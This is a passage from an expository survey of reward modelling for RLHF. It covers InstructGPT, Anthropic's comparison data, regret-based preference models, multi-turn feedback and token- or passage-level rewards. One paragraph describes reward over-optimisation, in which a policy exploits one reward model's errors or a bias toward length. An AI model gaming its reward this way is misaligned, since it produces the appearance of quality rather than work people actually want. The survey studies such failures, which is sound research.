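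The policy was much better than its predecessor all the same. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3. GPT-3 did better with worked examples in its prompt, but InstructGPT still won 71% of the time. (Two of the researchers had competed to write the best such prompt, and the one with the highest reward-model score won.)

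InstructGPT was trained on both human-written examples and rankings, so comparing it with GPT-3 measures their combined effect. The supervised model was trained only on the examples, which makes it a better baseline for testing the effect of the rankings. InstructGPT beat it 73% of the time.

These results are more convincing than those of 2019 and 2020 for two reasons. First, labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. Second, labellers prioritised helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. When a task required the model to use only the information in its prompt, as in summarisation, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

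Still, the score represents the judgement of labellers who saw only the prompt and had to guess what each customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a customer may have meant something else.

### Comparing turns of a conversation

The AI company Anthropic developed similar models in the same period. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, write the loss for a better and a worse text as

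$$L = \log\big(1 + e^{r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\big).$$

This is the comparison loss in another form, since $-\log \sigma(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$. They cite the 2017 paper on robots and Atari games as its source, but their formula doesn't sum over steps. Each $r$ is a single score that the model produces at the last token of the text.

Accuracy improved when the researchers marked the end of every text with a special token and read the score there. They suggest two reasons. First, a few more words can reverse the meaning of a text, as when "This mushroom is safe to eat" is followed by "if you boil it for a week". Second, without an end marker, the model has to produce a sensible score at every point where the text might stop.

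Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected comparisons during conversations. A crowdworker typed a message, saw two possible replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. Both replies followed the same conversation, so in the notation $r(x, y)$, the prompt $x$ is the whole conversation up to that point and $y$ is only the new reply. Askell and colleagues typically obtained three to five comparisons per conversation in their own tests.

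Unlike with summaries, the worker's choice of reply affects what comes next. A poor reply early on can spoil the rest of a conversation, and Askell and colleagues warn that this may bias comparisons between models. But the worker chooses before seeing where either reply leads, so judging a reply in the middle of a conversation is like judging a clip from the middle of a game.

#### Helpful and harmless

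Bai and colleagues collected two kinds of conversation. In one, workers asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply. The first kind tended to get better as it went on, and the second got worse. The researchers had workers pick the more harmful reply to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but they think this was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. They also believe that the difference between the two kinds of conversation creates subtle problems for RLHF.

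Reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other. A helpful answer to someone planning a bank robbery is harmful, so a model trained only to reward helpfulness will favour it. A Bradley–Terry model gives each item a single score, so it cannot represent a reply as better in one way and worse in another.

Training on both kinds of data together still worked, and it worked better with larger models. Because the score depends on the prompt as well as the reply, the model can give a high score to a detailed plan when the request is harmless and to a polite refusal when it is harmful. It has to weigh helpfulness against harm only for requests that are slightly dangerous.

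OpenAI had screened and trained its labellers, but Anthropic mostly let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues checked samples of the workers' writing instead of their choices, expecting good writers to be good judges too. The team updated the reward models and policies about once a week and gave the workers the new policies, so that later comparisons involved better replies.

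They also devised a test for over-optimisation that needs no further human labels. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. Then they trained a policy to maximise one model's score and checked it with the other. The two scores rose together until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model's scores were higher, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors peculiar to that model. The test cannot detect errors that both models share, such as overrating long responses because the workers tended to choose them.

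#### When comparisons help

Askell and colleagues tested when it is worth training a model on comparisons rather than training it to imitate good examples. They used both methods to distinguish better texts from worse ones, and found that comparisons did much better when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries. Comparisons gave little or no advantage when the outcome was binary, such as whether a program passes its tests. They noted that a loss that predicts whether each answer is correct would be more natural for such tasks.

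Human comparisons are expensive, so "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) first trained its reward models on millions of pairs from the internet. These included 5.8 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, one of which had more votes than the other. The models then needed fewer human comparisons.

When the comparison loss was the only loss in this stage, however, the models usually ended up worse than models that had skipped it. They improved once Askell and colleagues added the ordinary language-modelling loss on the better text in each pair. The researchers suspect that the comparison loss alone had taught the models trivial features such as the length of a text. One answer per pair is a weak signal for a network with billions of weights, and many shallow features will fit it.

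### Judges that see both candidates

Anthropic next changed who made the comparisons, which the loss does not depend on. *Constitutional AI* (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant from one that was only helpful, using AI feedback. As Zhu and colleagues note, the method still learned a reward model from preferences, but an AI model supplied the labels.

As of 2026, the comparison loss is still the standard starting point for reward models. Lambert's textbook builds its account of reward modelling on it, and in *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) call it a common choice for training on human preferences, although they decided against using it. A language model can now also judge replies by reading both candidates, writing out its reasoning and naming the better one, and for some tasks a program can check the answer directly.

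Robometer is a reward model for robots. It is trained on video comparisons, as in the 2017 work, but with far more data, including over a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. It starts from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, which processes images and text. During training, it receives an instruction and two videos and predicts which video shows the task done better.

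The difference from Bradley–Terry lies in what goes into the logistic function. For two videos $a$ and $b$,

$$\text{Bradley–Terry: } P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \text{joint comparison: } P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(f(a, b)\big).$$

In the first formula, the network scores each video separately, and only the loss combines the two scores. In the second, the network takes both videos as input together and can compare them detail by detail. In both cases, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability.

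Joint comparison did better than Bradley–Terry in Liang and colleagues' test on new robots and scenes. They measured how well each model's rewards ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (perfect). The Bradley–Terry version scored 0.325. The joint-comparison version scored 0.655 in the paper's text but 0.643 in its tables. If there were no ties, 0.325 would mean the model put 66% of pairs in the right order, and 0.643 would mean 82%.

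That gap is large, but it may reflect this particular system as much as the two losses. A version of Robometer without preference training scored 0.31 on the same test, so the Bradley–Terry loss barely improved the ranking. This is surprising, since the loss has worked in so many other systems. It did increase the average difference in reward between successes and failures, from 0.08 without preference training to 0.24.

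The comparisons also differed from those in earlier reward models, because the researchers constructed the pairs themselves instead of asking people which of two videos they preferred. They matched a success with a failure, a video of the right task with a video of a different one, or a recording with a copy that partly runs backwards. Most of these pairs have a clear right answer, whereas people choosing between two decent chatbot replies often disagree. The experiment doesn't show whether seeing both replies would help a model predict such choices.

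The same paper tests GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from 2025, as a judge instructed to describe two images and then say which is closer to the goal. It picked the better of two attempts 55.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Robometer. But GPT-5 mini saw only the last frame of each video and had no training for the task, so this was a weak version of the method.

Unlike Bradley–Terry, which gives each candidate a single score, a joint judge can represent cycles of preference. Its answer can also change when the two candidates swap places, so Liang and colleagues randomly put the better video first or second. They also gave both videos eight frames to stop the model from using length as a sign of quality.

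The main drawback of a joint judge is that it can't score a single candidate. Ranking nine replies takes 36 joint comparisons but only nine separate scores, and PPO needs a reward for each reply by itself. Alongside the comparisons, Robometer also learns to predict how much of the task the robot has completed in each frame of a single video, and that prediction serves as the reward. Training on comparisons of whole videos improves these predictions because the two share weights, so the method does not require the assumption that a person's choice depends on the sum of the rewards in a video.

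## Whether people judge a segment by the reward inside it

The 2017 formula works only if people choose between clips solely by total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Bradley Knox, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and four other researchers give a reason to doubt this. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the formula predicts that people will pick each equally often. The researchers suspect that most people would pick the one where the robot moves towards the goal.

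### Reward earned and opportunity lost

Their alternative is that people judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall *regret*. It is minus the sum of the clip's optimal advantages, which are zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. For two clips $c^1$ and $c^2$, the two models are

$$\text{Partial return:}\quad P[c^1 \succ c^2] = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s^1_t, a^1_t) - \sum_t r(s^2_t, a^2_t)\Big)$$

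$$\text{Regret:}\quad P[c^1 \succ c^2] = \sigma\Big(\sum_t A^*(s^1_t, a^1_t) - \sum_t A^*(s^2_t, a^2_t)\Big).$$

If transitions are deterministic, each optimal advantage equals $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$, where $V^*$ is the return available under the best possible behaviour. The values in the middle of the clip cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{regret}(c) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

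Regret is therefore the return available at the start, minus what the clip earned and what is still available when it stops.

Suppose the robot's goal is five steps away, so $V^*$ is −5 at the start. Moving two steps towards the goal earns −2 and leaves the robot three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Moving two steps in the opposite direction also earns −2 but leaves it seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

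The models can also make different predictions when an outcome depends on luck. Suppose one clip shows someone buying a winning lottery ticket and another shows someone keeping the money. The partial return model predicts that people will prefer the first clip. The regret model predicts that they will prefer the second, because buying the ticket was a bad decision whatever happened next. The researchers suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on how they are asked.

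### Choices in a delivery game

To test the two models on people whose goals they knew, the researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Each move costs one or two dollars depending on the road surface, a coin adds a dollar, a roadblock subtracts a dollar, reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep loses 50. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 participants.

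Both models used the game's true rewards, with one scaling factor fitted to the choices. On choices not used for fitting, the average comparison loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to a typical probability for the option people chose of about 54% under partial return, 57% under regret and 50% under guessing. Regret fitted better, but neither model predicted individual choices very well.

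A second, more direct test used pairs with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to prefer the path that improved the van's prospects more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. Partial return can't explain this, because it ignores where a path starts and ends.

The researchers also trained reward functions on the choices and computed the best policy for each. With about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the partial return model, and with 180 or more, both always did. However, the researchers had collected part of the data solely to improve the partial return model's performance, and without that part it did worse than moving at random.

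The game was designed to be hard to play perfectly, so participants could not always have known the best route. That makes regret's better fit more impressive. But a grid with prices in dollars is very different from a video of a robot, and participants knew the reward function, which labellers normally don't.

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* also proves that, with unlimited comparisons, the regret model is *identifiable*, meaning that every reward function that best fits the choices leads to the same optimal policies as the true one. Clips with zero regret rank above all others and contain exactly the optimal actions, so the ranking alone is enough to identify the best behaviour.

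Partial return can fail in three ways, one of which involves people who never make mistakes. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and refusing it earns nothing. The gamble is worth taking, but would not be if the prize were 9. Someone who never makes mistakes ranks winning above refusing and refusing above losing in both cases, so their choices between outcomes don't show whether to gamble. Real people do make mistakes, and how often they contradict a ranking indicates the size of the differences in reward, so this failure matters less in practice than the other two.

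Comparisons of equal-length clips can't detect a constant added to every step's reward, but when episodes vary in length, that constant can reverse the goal. For example, if a robot meant to reach a target earns +1 for each step instead of −1, its best policy is never to arrive.

The third failure occurs when each segment is a single step, as when a labeller compares whole replies from a language model. The discount factor then has no effect on the partial return, so one can't infer from the comparisons how much later rewards should count. This matters only if the conversation continues after the reply.

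### An advantage used as a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why systems trained with the 2017 formula work so well even if people judge by regret. The reward and regret models both put a sum over steps into the logistic function, and training works the same way whether the terms of that sum are rewards or advantages. If the choices reflect regret, the network learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which the engineers then use as a reward.

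If the advantage is learned perfectly, this mistake does not harm the final policy. In every state, the best actions have an advantage of zero and all others have a negative advantage. The highest possible total is therefore zero, and an agent reaches it only by always taking a best action. The discount factor makes no difference, because discounted zeros still sum to zero.

Using the advantage as the reward can even make learning easier. In the example with the goal, the true reward is −1 for a step in either direction, so the agent has to discover by trial and error which way is shorter. The advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, so the agent can tell from each step whether it went the right way. In tests on 100 small grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantage than with the true reward. Taking the action with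 the highest advantage in each state would be simpler still, and would require no reinforcement learning.

However, a network learns the advantage only approximately, so the highest learned advantage in a state may be slightly above or below zero. These errors can add up if the agent can revisit states. If some loop has a positive total, the agent will repeat it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode even when it would do better to continue. Knox and colleagues compared using the learned advantage as a reward with picking the action with the highest learned advantage. The results differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of them.

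They address this by extending clips that reach the end of an episode with steps that give no reward. This brings the highest advantage in each state closer to zero, but not all the way.

#### Language models as a case of regret

Knox and colleagues apply the same argument to InstructGPT, ChatGPT and similar assistants. These systems learn a score for one reply and then train the policy as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. Knox and colleagues object that nobody has justified this for multi-turn conversations, where rewards would normally add up across turns.

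If the scores are optimal advantages, the objection no longer applies. An advantage already includes a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, so the best policy is to pick the highest-scoring reply at each turn. Only the interpretation of the scores changes, not the program. This argument treats a whole reply as one action and leaves open whether to train token by token.

This makes the existing method more coherent, but it assumes a lot about labellers. Someone comparing two replies mid-conversation would have to anticipate how the conversation could best go after each. The evidence that people judge this way comes from the delivery game, where a few moves usually show whether the van is getting closer to its destination.

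### Changing how people judge

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit a given preference model, rather than find the model that best fits their choices. Using the delivery game, they compared each intervention with a control group and measured how well the intended model predicted people's choices.

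| Intervention | Intended model: partial return | Intended model: regret |
|---|---|---|
| Display each path's partial return or regret | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teach people to calculate it | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | Clear shift | No clear shift |
| Change the question | Small shift | Shift within the range of chance |

The first intervention is only a proof of concept, because it requires the true reward function. Changing the question is much easier. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Christiano and colleagues did something similar in 2017 when they told people to consider only what they saw in a clip. Their labellers may therefore have followed the partial-return model more closely than people would without instructions.

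Teaching people to calculate regret probably failed to carry over to a new game because it was tiring. People taught this method reported more difficulty concentrating than those taught to add up rewards. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people's choices in the new game already fitted regret better than trained people's choices fitted partial return.

When people's choices matched the preference model more closely, the resulting reward functions were usually better, but not always. In the original game, people taught to judge by partial return did so, yet the reward functions trained on their choices performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems described above. Even choices that follow partial return closely don't supply the information it leaves out.

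In every experiment except the first, each group had only nine or ten people. The researchers also excluded many participants for misunderstanding the game. In the teaching experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the group that learned about regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

### When people are wrong about what comes next

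The regret model assumes that people know the best possible behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give an example where they don't. A robot on a grid is looking for treasure to its right. A person prefers a path to the left because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. A learning program that knows the real layout and assumes the person does too will conclude that there is a large reward on the left.

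They propose that people judge a clip by its *bootstrapped return*,

$$\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{\text{end}}),$$

where $V$ is the person's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong. Training learns $r$ and $V$ separately. In the example, the mistaken belief ends up in $V$, and $r$ still describes a person who wants treasure. In chess, likewise, $V$ can reflect that capturing a queen usually helps, while $r$ rewards only winning. The method also works if people do judge by partial return, because $V$ can simply be zero. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same formula, with the optimal value function as $V$.

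Marklund and Van Roy cite the 2017 robot results as a sign that people take future rewards into account, since the learned rewards there seemed to anticipate later ones. This is weak evidence about people, because the clearest case, in which the learned reward worked better than the true one, came from a simulated judge that only added up the rewards in each clip.

### Complete and unfinished responses

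For complete responses to one prompt, the two models make the same predictions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* states that this holds in general when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. The token-by-token version below is derived from the paper's definitions, but the paper does not state it.

Suppose a response $y$ to prompt $x$ has $T$ tokens and earns a terminal reward $R(y)$, with no discounting. The state $s_1$ is the prompt, and $s_{T+1}$ is the end of the episode, where the value is zero. Adding up the optimal advantages gives

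$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^*(s_t, y_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)\big] = R(y) - V^*(x).$$

The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a person compares two responses:

$$\big[R(y_1) - V^*(x)\big] - \big[R(y_2) - V^*(x)\big] = R(y_1) - R(y_2).$$

Comparisons between complete responses to the same prompt can't show which preference model people follow, however many are collected. A text reward model may have learned $R(y)$ or $R(y) - V^*(x)$, which differ by a constant for each prompt. The comparisons can't determine that constant, and it doesn't change the best policy. Researchers building summarisers in 2019 and 2020 could leave the question open because each summary ended its episode.

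The models again make different predictions if people compare unfinished responses. Suppose $V^*$ is 0.8 at the prompt, 0.7 after one opening and 0.2 after another. Neither opening has earned any reward yet.

| Pair | Partial returns | Prediction for the first | Regrets | Prediction for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete responses with rewards of 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.1 and 0.6 | 0.62 |
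| Openings with values of 0.7 and 0.2 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.1 and 0.6 | 0.62 |

Regret gives an opening the same score as its best possible completion, while partial return scores all openings equally, however promising they are.

But readers are more likely to judge text by how it will probably continue than by its best possible completion. Without a limit on length, almost every opening has an excellent completion. Even one that contains a false statement can continue with "No, that's wrong" and then a perfect answer. The false statement would therefore hardly lower $V^*$, and the regret model would also predict close to 0.50.

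Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, build a version of this into their model. For each step of a response, they define regret as

$$V^{\pi^*}(s_t) - Q^{\mu}(s_t, a_t),$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that actually wrote the text and $Q^{\mu}$ is the return to expect if that policy continues after the step. The comparison is between the best that could have happened from that point and what probably will happen. If the best continuation of a half-finished proof is worth 0.7 but the model that wrote it usually gets only 0.3, the lower number counts.

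They support this with psychology research that found people imagine how events will unfold and compare decisions with the alternatives. They also report consistent gains on mathematics benchmarks and human-preference datasets. These gains are only indirect evidence of how people judge unfinished text, though, since a training method can work well for other reasons.

### One turn of a conversation

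A reply in the middle of a conversation is complete as a text but is only one step of a longer episode. Let $h$ be the conversation so far and $h'$ the conversation after the reply $y$ and the user's next message. The definition of the optimal advantage gives

$$A^*(h, y) = r(h, y) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(h')\big] - V^*(h).$$

The last term still cancels between two replies to the same conversation, but the middle term, the expected value of what follows, does not. The models can therefore give different results.

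Suppose someone asks who won the football final without specifying which kind of football. In this example with invented numbers, a direct answer gives half of users what they want, so it earns an average reward of 0.5 and ends the conversation. A clarifying question earns nothing immediately but leads to an answer that earns 0.9. Under the partial-return model, the direct answer has a 62% chance of being preferred. Under the regret model, the question has a 60% chance of being preferred because its total reward is 0.4 higher.

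Labellers may well judge a segment by its partial return because they can't see what follows. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why assistants so often guess what a user means instead of asking. They used simulated users to answer each clarifying question, let the model respond, and ranked the question by how often the final answer was the one the user wanted. They ranked a direct answer above any question that did no better, to discourage needless questions.

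This improved F1 by 4% to 5% over training on ordinary labels for three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. F1 here measures how well a model's answers match those that different users expected. The users were simulated and the answers were a few words long, so a good outcome was much clearer than in most conversations.

#### Single replies and whole conversations

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) went further in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* and compared whole conversations. They argue that a rater can't know whether asking the user a question was better than giving an answer without seeing how the user reacts. In their main experiment, one language model plays a teacher and another plays a student with a preferred way of learning, such as class discussion. A third model, Gemini Ultra, supplies the preferences between conversations.

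One language-model teacher was trained on comparisons of single replies and another on comparisons of complete lessons, both using a Bradley–Terry reward model. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, the teacher trained on complete lessons won 55% of comparisons against the other at 770 million parameters and 82% at 3 billion. A third teacher, trained with a method that compares lessons directly without scoring each one, won 72% and 95% against the single-reply teacher at the same sizes.

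Another baseline shows that looking ahead is not enough by itself. For each pair of replies, the program continued both lessons to the end and labelled the reply that led to the better lesson as the preferred one. With a smaller model as the judge, the teacher trained on these labels won 48.5% of comparisons against the teacher trained on ordinary single-reply labels and 41% against the teacher trained on complete lessons.

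Lang and colleagues suggest that such labels go out of date. They measure how a lesson goes if the original teacher continues it, and the teacher changes during training. This may be why looking ahead worked better for Zhang and colleagues, who used the same fixed model to answer after every clarifying question. The original definition of regret avoids the problem by assuming the best possible continuation, which nobody can observe in a real conversation.

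The lessons experiment shows that the unit of comparison can matter even when the loss stays the same. It can't show how people judge conversations, because no people took part. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) surveys several methods researchers have since developed for training on whole conversations, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues believe that few training pipelines use multi-turn comparisons yet.

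The same reasoning applies to one stage of an agent's task. Suppose two coding agents have each spent ten minutes on a bug without fixing it. One has made a quick edit, and the other has written a test that reproduces the bug. If the only reward comes when the bug is fixed, both have a partial return of zero. A person who prefers the second agent's work is judging how likely it is to fix the bug, and a reward model trained on that choice learns something closer to an advantage than to a reward.

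### Reasons to keep the sum

Partial return still has practical advantages. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who also worked on the 2022 paper that proposed the regret model, call partial return appealing because it is simpler and much research already uses it. The reward network's outputs go straight into the partial-return loss. With regret, every change to the reward function can change the best behaviour and therefore $V^*$, so the program has to estimate $V^*$ again.

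In 2022, Knox and colleagues used a shortcut to estimate $V^*$ in the delivery game. They calculated in advance what each of a set of policies would encounter, such as how many coins and roadblocks, then based the estimate on whichever policy was best under the current reward. This works only if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They acknowledge that learning a reward function this way for a large language model is still a research problem.

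The extra work would also gain nothing for single, complete replies, since both models lead to the same loss. The 2023 results show that even for longer tasks, training with the simpler model can produce a good policy when people judge by regret. The main problem arises when the environment changes. If a road closes, a reward of 50 dollars for reaching the destination is still right, but an advantage function that favours driving down that road is now wrong.

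## Rewards summed over tokens, sentences or passages

InstructGPT's reward model gives PPO one number for each reply, and a value network has to estimate which tokens contributed to it. From 2023, several groups tried to get finer-grained scores from the reward model itself. They returned to the 2017 design, in which a network scores small steps and the comparison loss depends only on the combined score. The training data were still choices between complete responses, so they needed no new kind of label.

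Suppose a response divides into $T$ units, and $r_t$ is the reward for unit $t$ given the prompt and everything before it. For two responses to the same prompt, the probability that the first is preferred is

$$P(y^1 \succ y^2) = \sigma\big(f(r^1_1, \dots, r^1_{T_1}) - f(r^2_1, \dots, r^2_{T_2})\big).$$

If the units are the steps of a clip and $f$ is a sum, this is Christiano and colleagues' formula. The text methods differ from one another in unit size and choice of $f$.

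### Rewards for single tokens

In *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave every token a reward between 0 and 1. They sampled several responses to each input, combined each response's token rewards into one score, and fitted the scores to a ranking with the Plackett–Luce model. With two responses and summed token rewards, their loss reduces to the one from 2017.

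Automatic measures, not people, supplied the rankings. In one task, a small language model wrote five-token prompts to help a second model classify film reviews or news stories. The ranking depended on how clearly the second model favoured the right class. In the other task, a model summarised news articles, and Meteor, a standard measure of similarity to human-written summaries, ranked the results.

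The researchers then trained each policy on the token rewards without a value network. For the classification prompts, training raised or lowered each token's probability according to that token's own reward, regardless of what followed. Readers of the 2020 summarisation paper had debated this one-step horizon, which works only if each token's reward reflects its effect on the rest of the text. For the summaries, the policy learned to imitate human-written examples, with each token weighted by its share of the total reward.

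On a set of film reviews, the token-level method's five-token prompts gave 92.6% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for RLPrompt, an earlier system that trains on one reward for the whole prompt. The gap widened with length, to 80.9% against 65.2% at 20 tokens, which fits the idea that a single reward at the end becomes harder to learn from as the text gets longer. But both methods did worse with longer prompts, and many of the token-level method's longer prompts mostly repeated words such as "Movie". Yang and colleagues concede that RLPrompt might have needed different settings for long prompts.

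Twenty people rated summaries of 100 articles on a five-point scale. The token-level method averaged 3.61, compared with 3.17 for PPO after supervised training and 3.88 for human-written summaries. The PPO baseline optimised an automatic measure directly and used a different training algorithm, so the finer reward is only one possible reason for the gap between the two methods.

### Sums, averages and length

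Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the predicted preference between clips of equal length, like those used in 2017, but it can change the preference between text responses of different lengths. Suppose response A has 10 tokens with a reward of 0.2 each, and response B has 30 tokens with a reward of 0.1 each. The sums are 2 and 3, so B has a 0.73 probability of being preferred. If 0.1 is subtracted from every token's reward, the sums become 1 and 0, and B's probability falls to 0.27, although the difference in reward per token is still 0.1.

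The constant in a sum over tokens is therefore a penalty or a bonus for each extra token, and comparisons between responses of different lengths help to determine it. If labellers tend to choose longer responses, training raises the constant. A network with unrestricted outputs could also learn a negative constant, but Yang and colleagues' rewards can't go below zero, so an extra token can never lower the sum. They looked for other ways to combine the rewards because of this bias toward longer responses.

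Their main alternative was an average,

$$f_{\text{avg}} = \frac{C}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where $C$ is the mean length of the responses being compared. It keeps the scores on about the same scale as a sum. In the example, $C$ is 20, so A scores 4 and B scores 2, and B's probability is 0.12. Subtracting 0.1 from every reward lowers both scores by 2 and leaves the probability at 0.12.

Averaging the rewards removes the effect of the constant but makes a different assumption about what people prefer. Suppose an answer has two sentences worth 3 each, and the writer adds a useful third sentence worth 1. The sum rises from 6 to 7, while the average falls from 3 to 2.3. An average therefore fits a reader who dislikes padding, while a sum fits one who wants every relevant point. The network can reduce this difference because each reward depends on the preceding text, so a repeated sentence can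 get a low reward the second time. Averaging also changes how strongly training adjusts each token's reward. With a sum, the gradient is equally large for every token in both responses, but with an average it is three times as large for each of A's 10 tokens as for each of B's 30.

Yang and colleagues also tried a soft minimum and a soft maximum, the latter because they thought one key word could make a prompt effective. The table gives the summaries' scores on ROUGE-1, which counts single-word matches.

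| Way of combining token rewards | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 40.94 | 33.62 |
| Soft minimum | 40.78 | 33.57 |
| Sum | 40.70 | 33.27 |
| Soft maximum | 39.98 | 32.50 |
| Supervised training only | 38.88 | 31.79 |

The average beat the sum by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, though the results varied by less than 0.1 across three runs. Since Meteor produced the preferences, this isn't evidence about whether people judge text by a sum or an average.

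The soft maximum has its own length bias. Its formula is $C\beta \log \sum_t e^{r_t/\beta}$, which equals $C(r + \beta \log T)$ when all $T$ rewards equal $r$. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 2$, the $C\beta \log T$ term favours B over A by about 44 points, while rewards between 0 and 1 can shift the gap by at most 20, so the longer response would win whatever its token rewards were. The soft minimum has the opposite bias. Yang and colleagues explain the soft maximum's poor result by saying that a few keywords rarely identify a good summary, but length may be part of the reason. On the classification task, where every prompt had five tokens, the soft maximum did about as well as the average.

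### Passages of a few words

A token is often only a fragment of a word, such as "redd" or "cod", and its contribution may depend on what comes next. Two of the same researchers, with colleagues, therefore divided each response into longer passages, which they estimate at three to seven words on average (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*).

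The passage boundaries come from the supervised model that training starts from. The entropy of its next-token probabilities is high when many tokens are plausible and low when one is nearly certain. The start of a new idea is harder to predict than the second half of a familiar phrase, so a token begins a new passage if the entropy before it exceeds a cutoff, usually 1.75. In natural-logarithm units, that is the entropy of an even choice among about six tokens.

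The reward model scores each passage, and the score for the response is the plain average,

$$f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where $T$ is now the number of passages. Yin and colleagues chose it after looking at examples in their training data, where the preferred responses seemed better on average, and they say other data may need a different formula.

They trained a separate reward model for each unit on a large collection of public preference data, then used PPO to train a 3.8-billion-parameter policy. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard are benchmarks in which a language model compares each response with one from a reference model. The AlpacaEval figures below are win rates adjusted for response length.

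| Unit that receives a reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 18.89% | 25.1% | 1,473 |
| Whole response | 27.05% | 31.3% | 2,164 |
| "Sentence" | 25.56% | 32.8% | 2,626 |
| Passage | 31.05% | 34.0% | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.82% | 27.2% | 1,940 |

Passage rewards did best on both benchmarks, but token rewards barely beat whole-response rewards on AlpacaEval and did worse on Arena-Hard. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, token rewards clearly beat whole-response rewards on both benchmarks, and passage rewards beat token rewards. The "sentence" row is a weak test of sentence-level rewards because the program also split the text at commas and colons.

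#### Trained on an average, paid as a sum

The reward model learned from average passage rewards, but PPO maximises their sum, which brings the length problem back in another form. Adding 5 to every passage's reward doesn't change the difference between any two averages, so no comparison can rule it out. But each extra passage the policy wrote would then add 5 more to the sum.

Yin and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling the rewards before PPO. They measured the mean and standard deviation of passage rewards at each relative position in a response and fitted a simple curve to each. They then subtracted the fitted mean for a passage's position from its reward and divided by the fitted standard deviation, so a typical passage has a reward of about zero wherever it appears. Without rescaling, the AlpacaEval score fell from 31.05% to 19.64% and responses grew longer. Using a single mean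 and standard deviation for all passages gave a score of 17.34%, which the researchers attribute to differences between the typical rewards of early and late passages.

They also divided each passage's reward equally among its tokens. Assigning the whole reward to one token instead produced longer responses, which scored lower on AlpacaEval (25.98%) but higher on Arena-Hard (39.1%). Giving the full reward to every token in the passage produced much shorter responses. All three versions used the same passage rewards, so small differences in how rewards are assigned to tokens can change a policy's behaviour a good deal.

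### Sentences with learned weights

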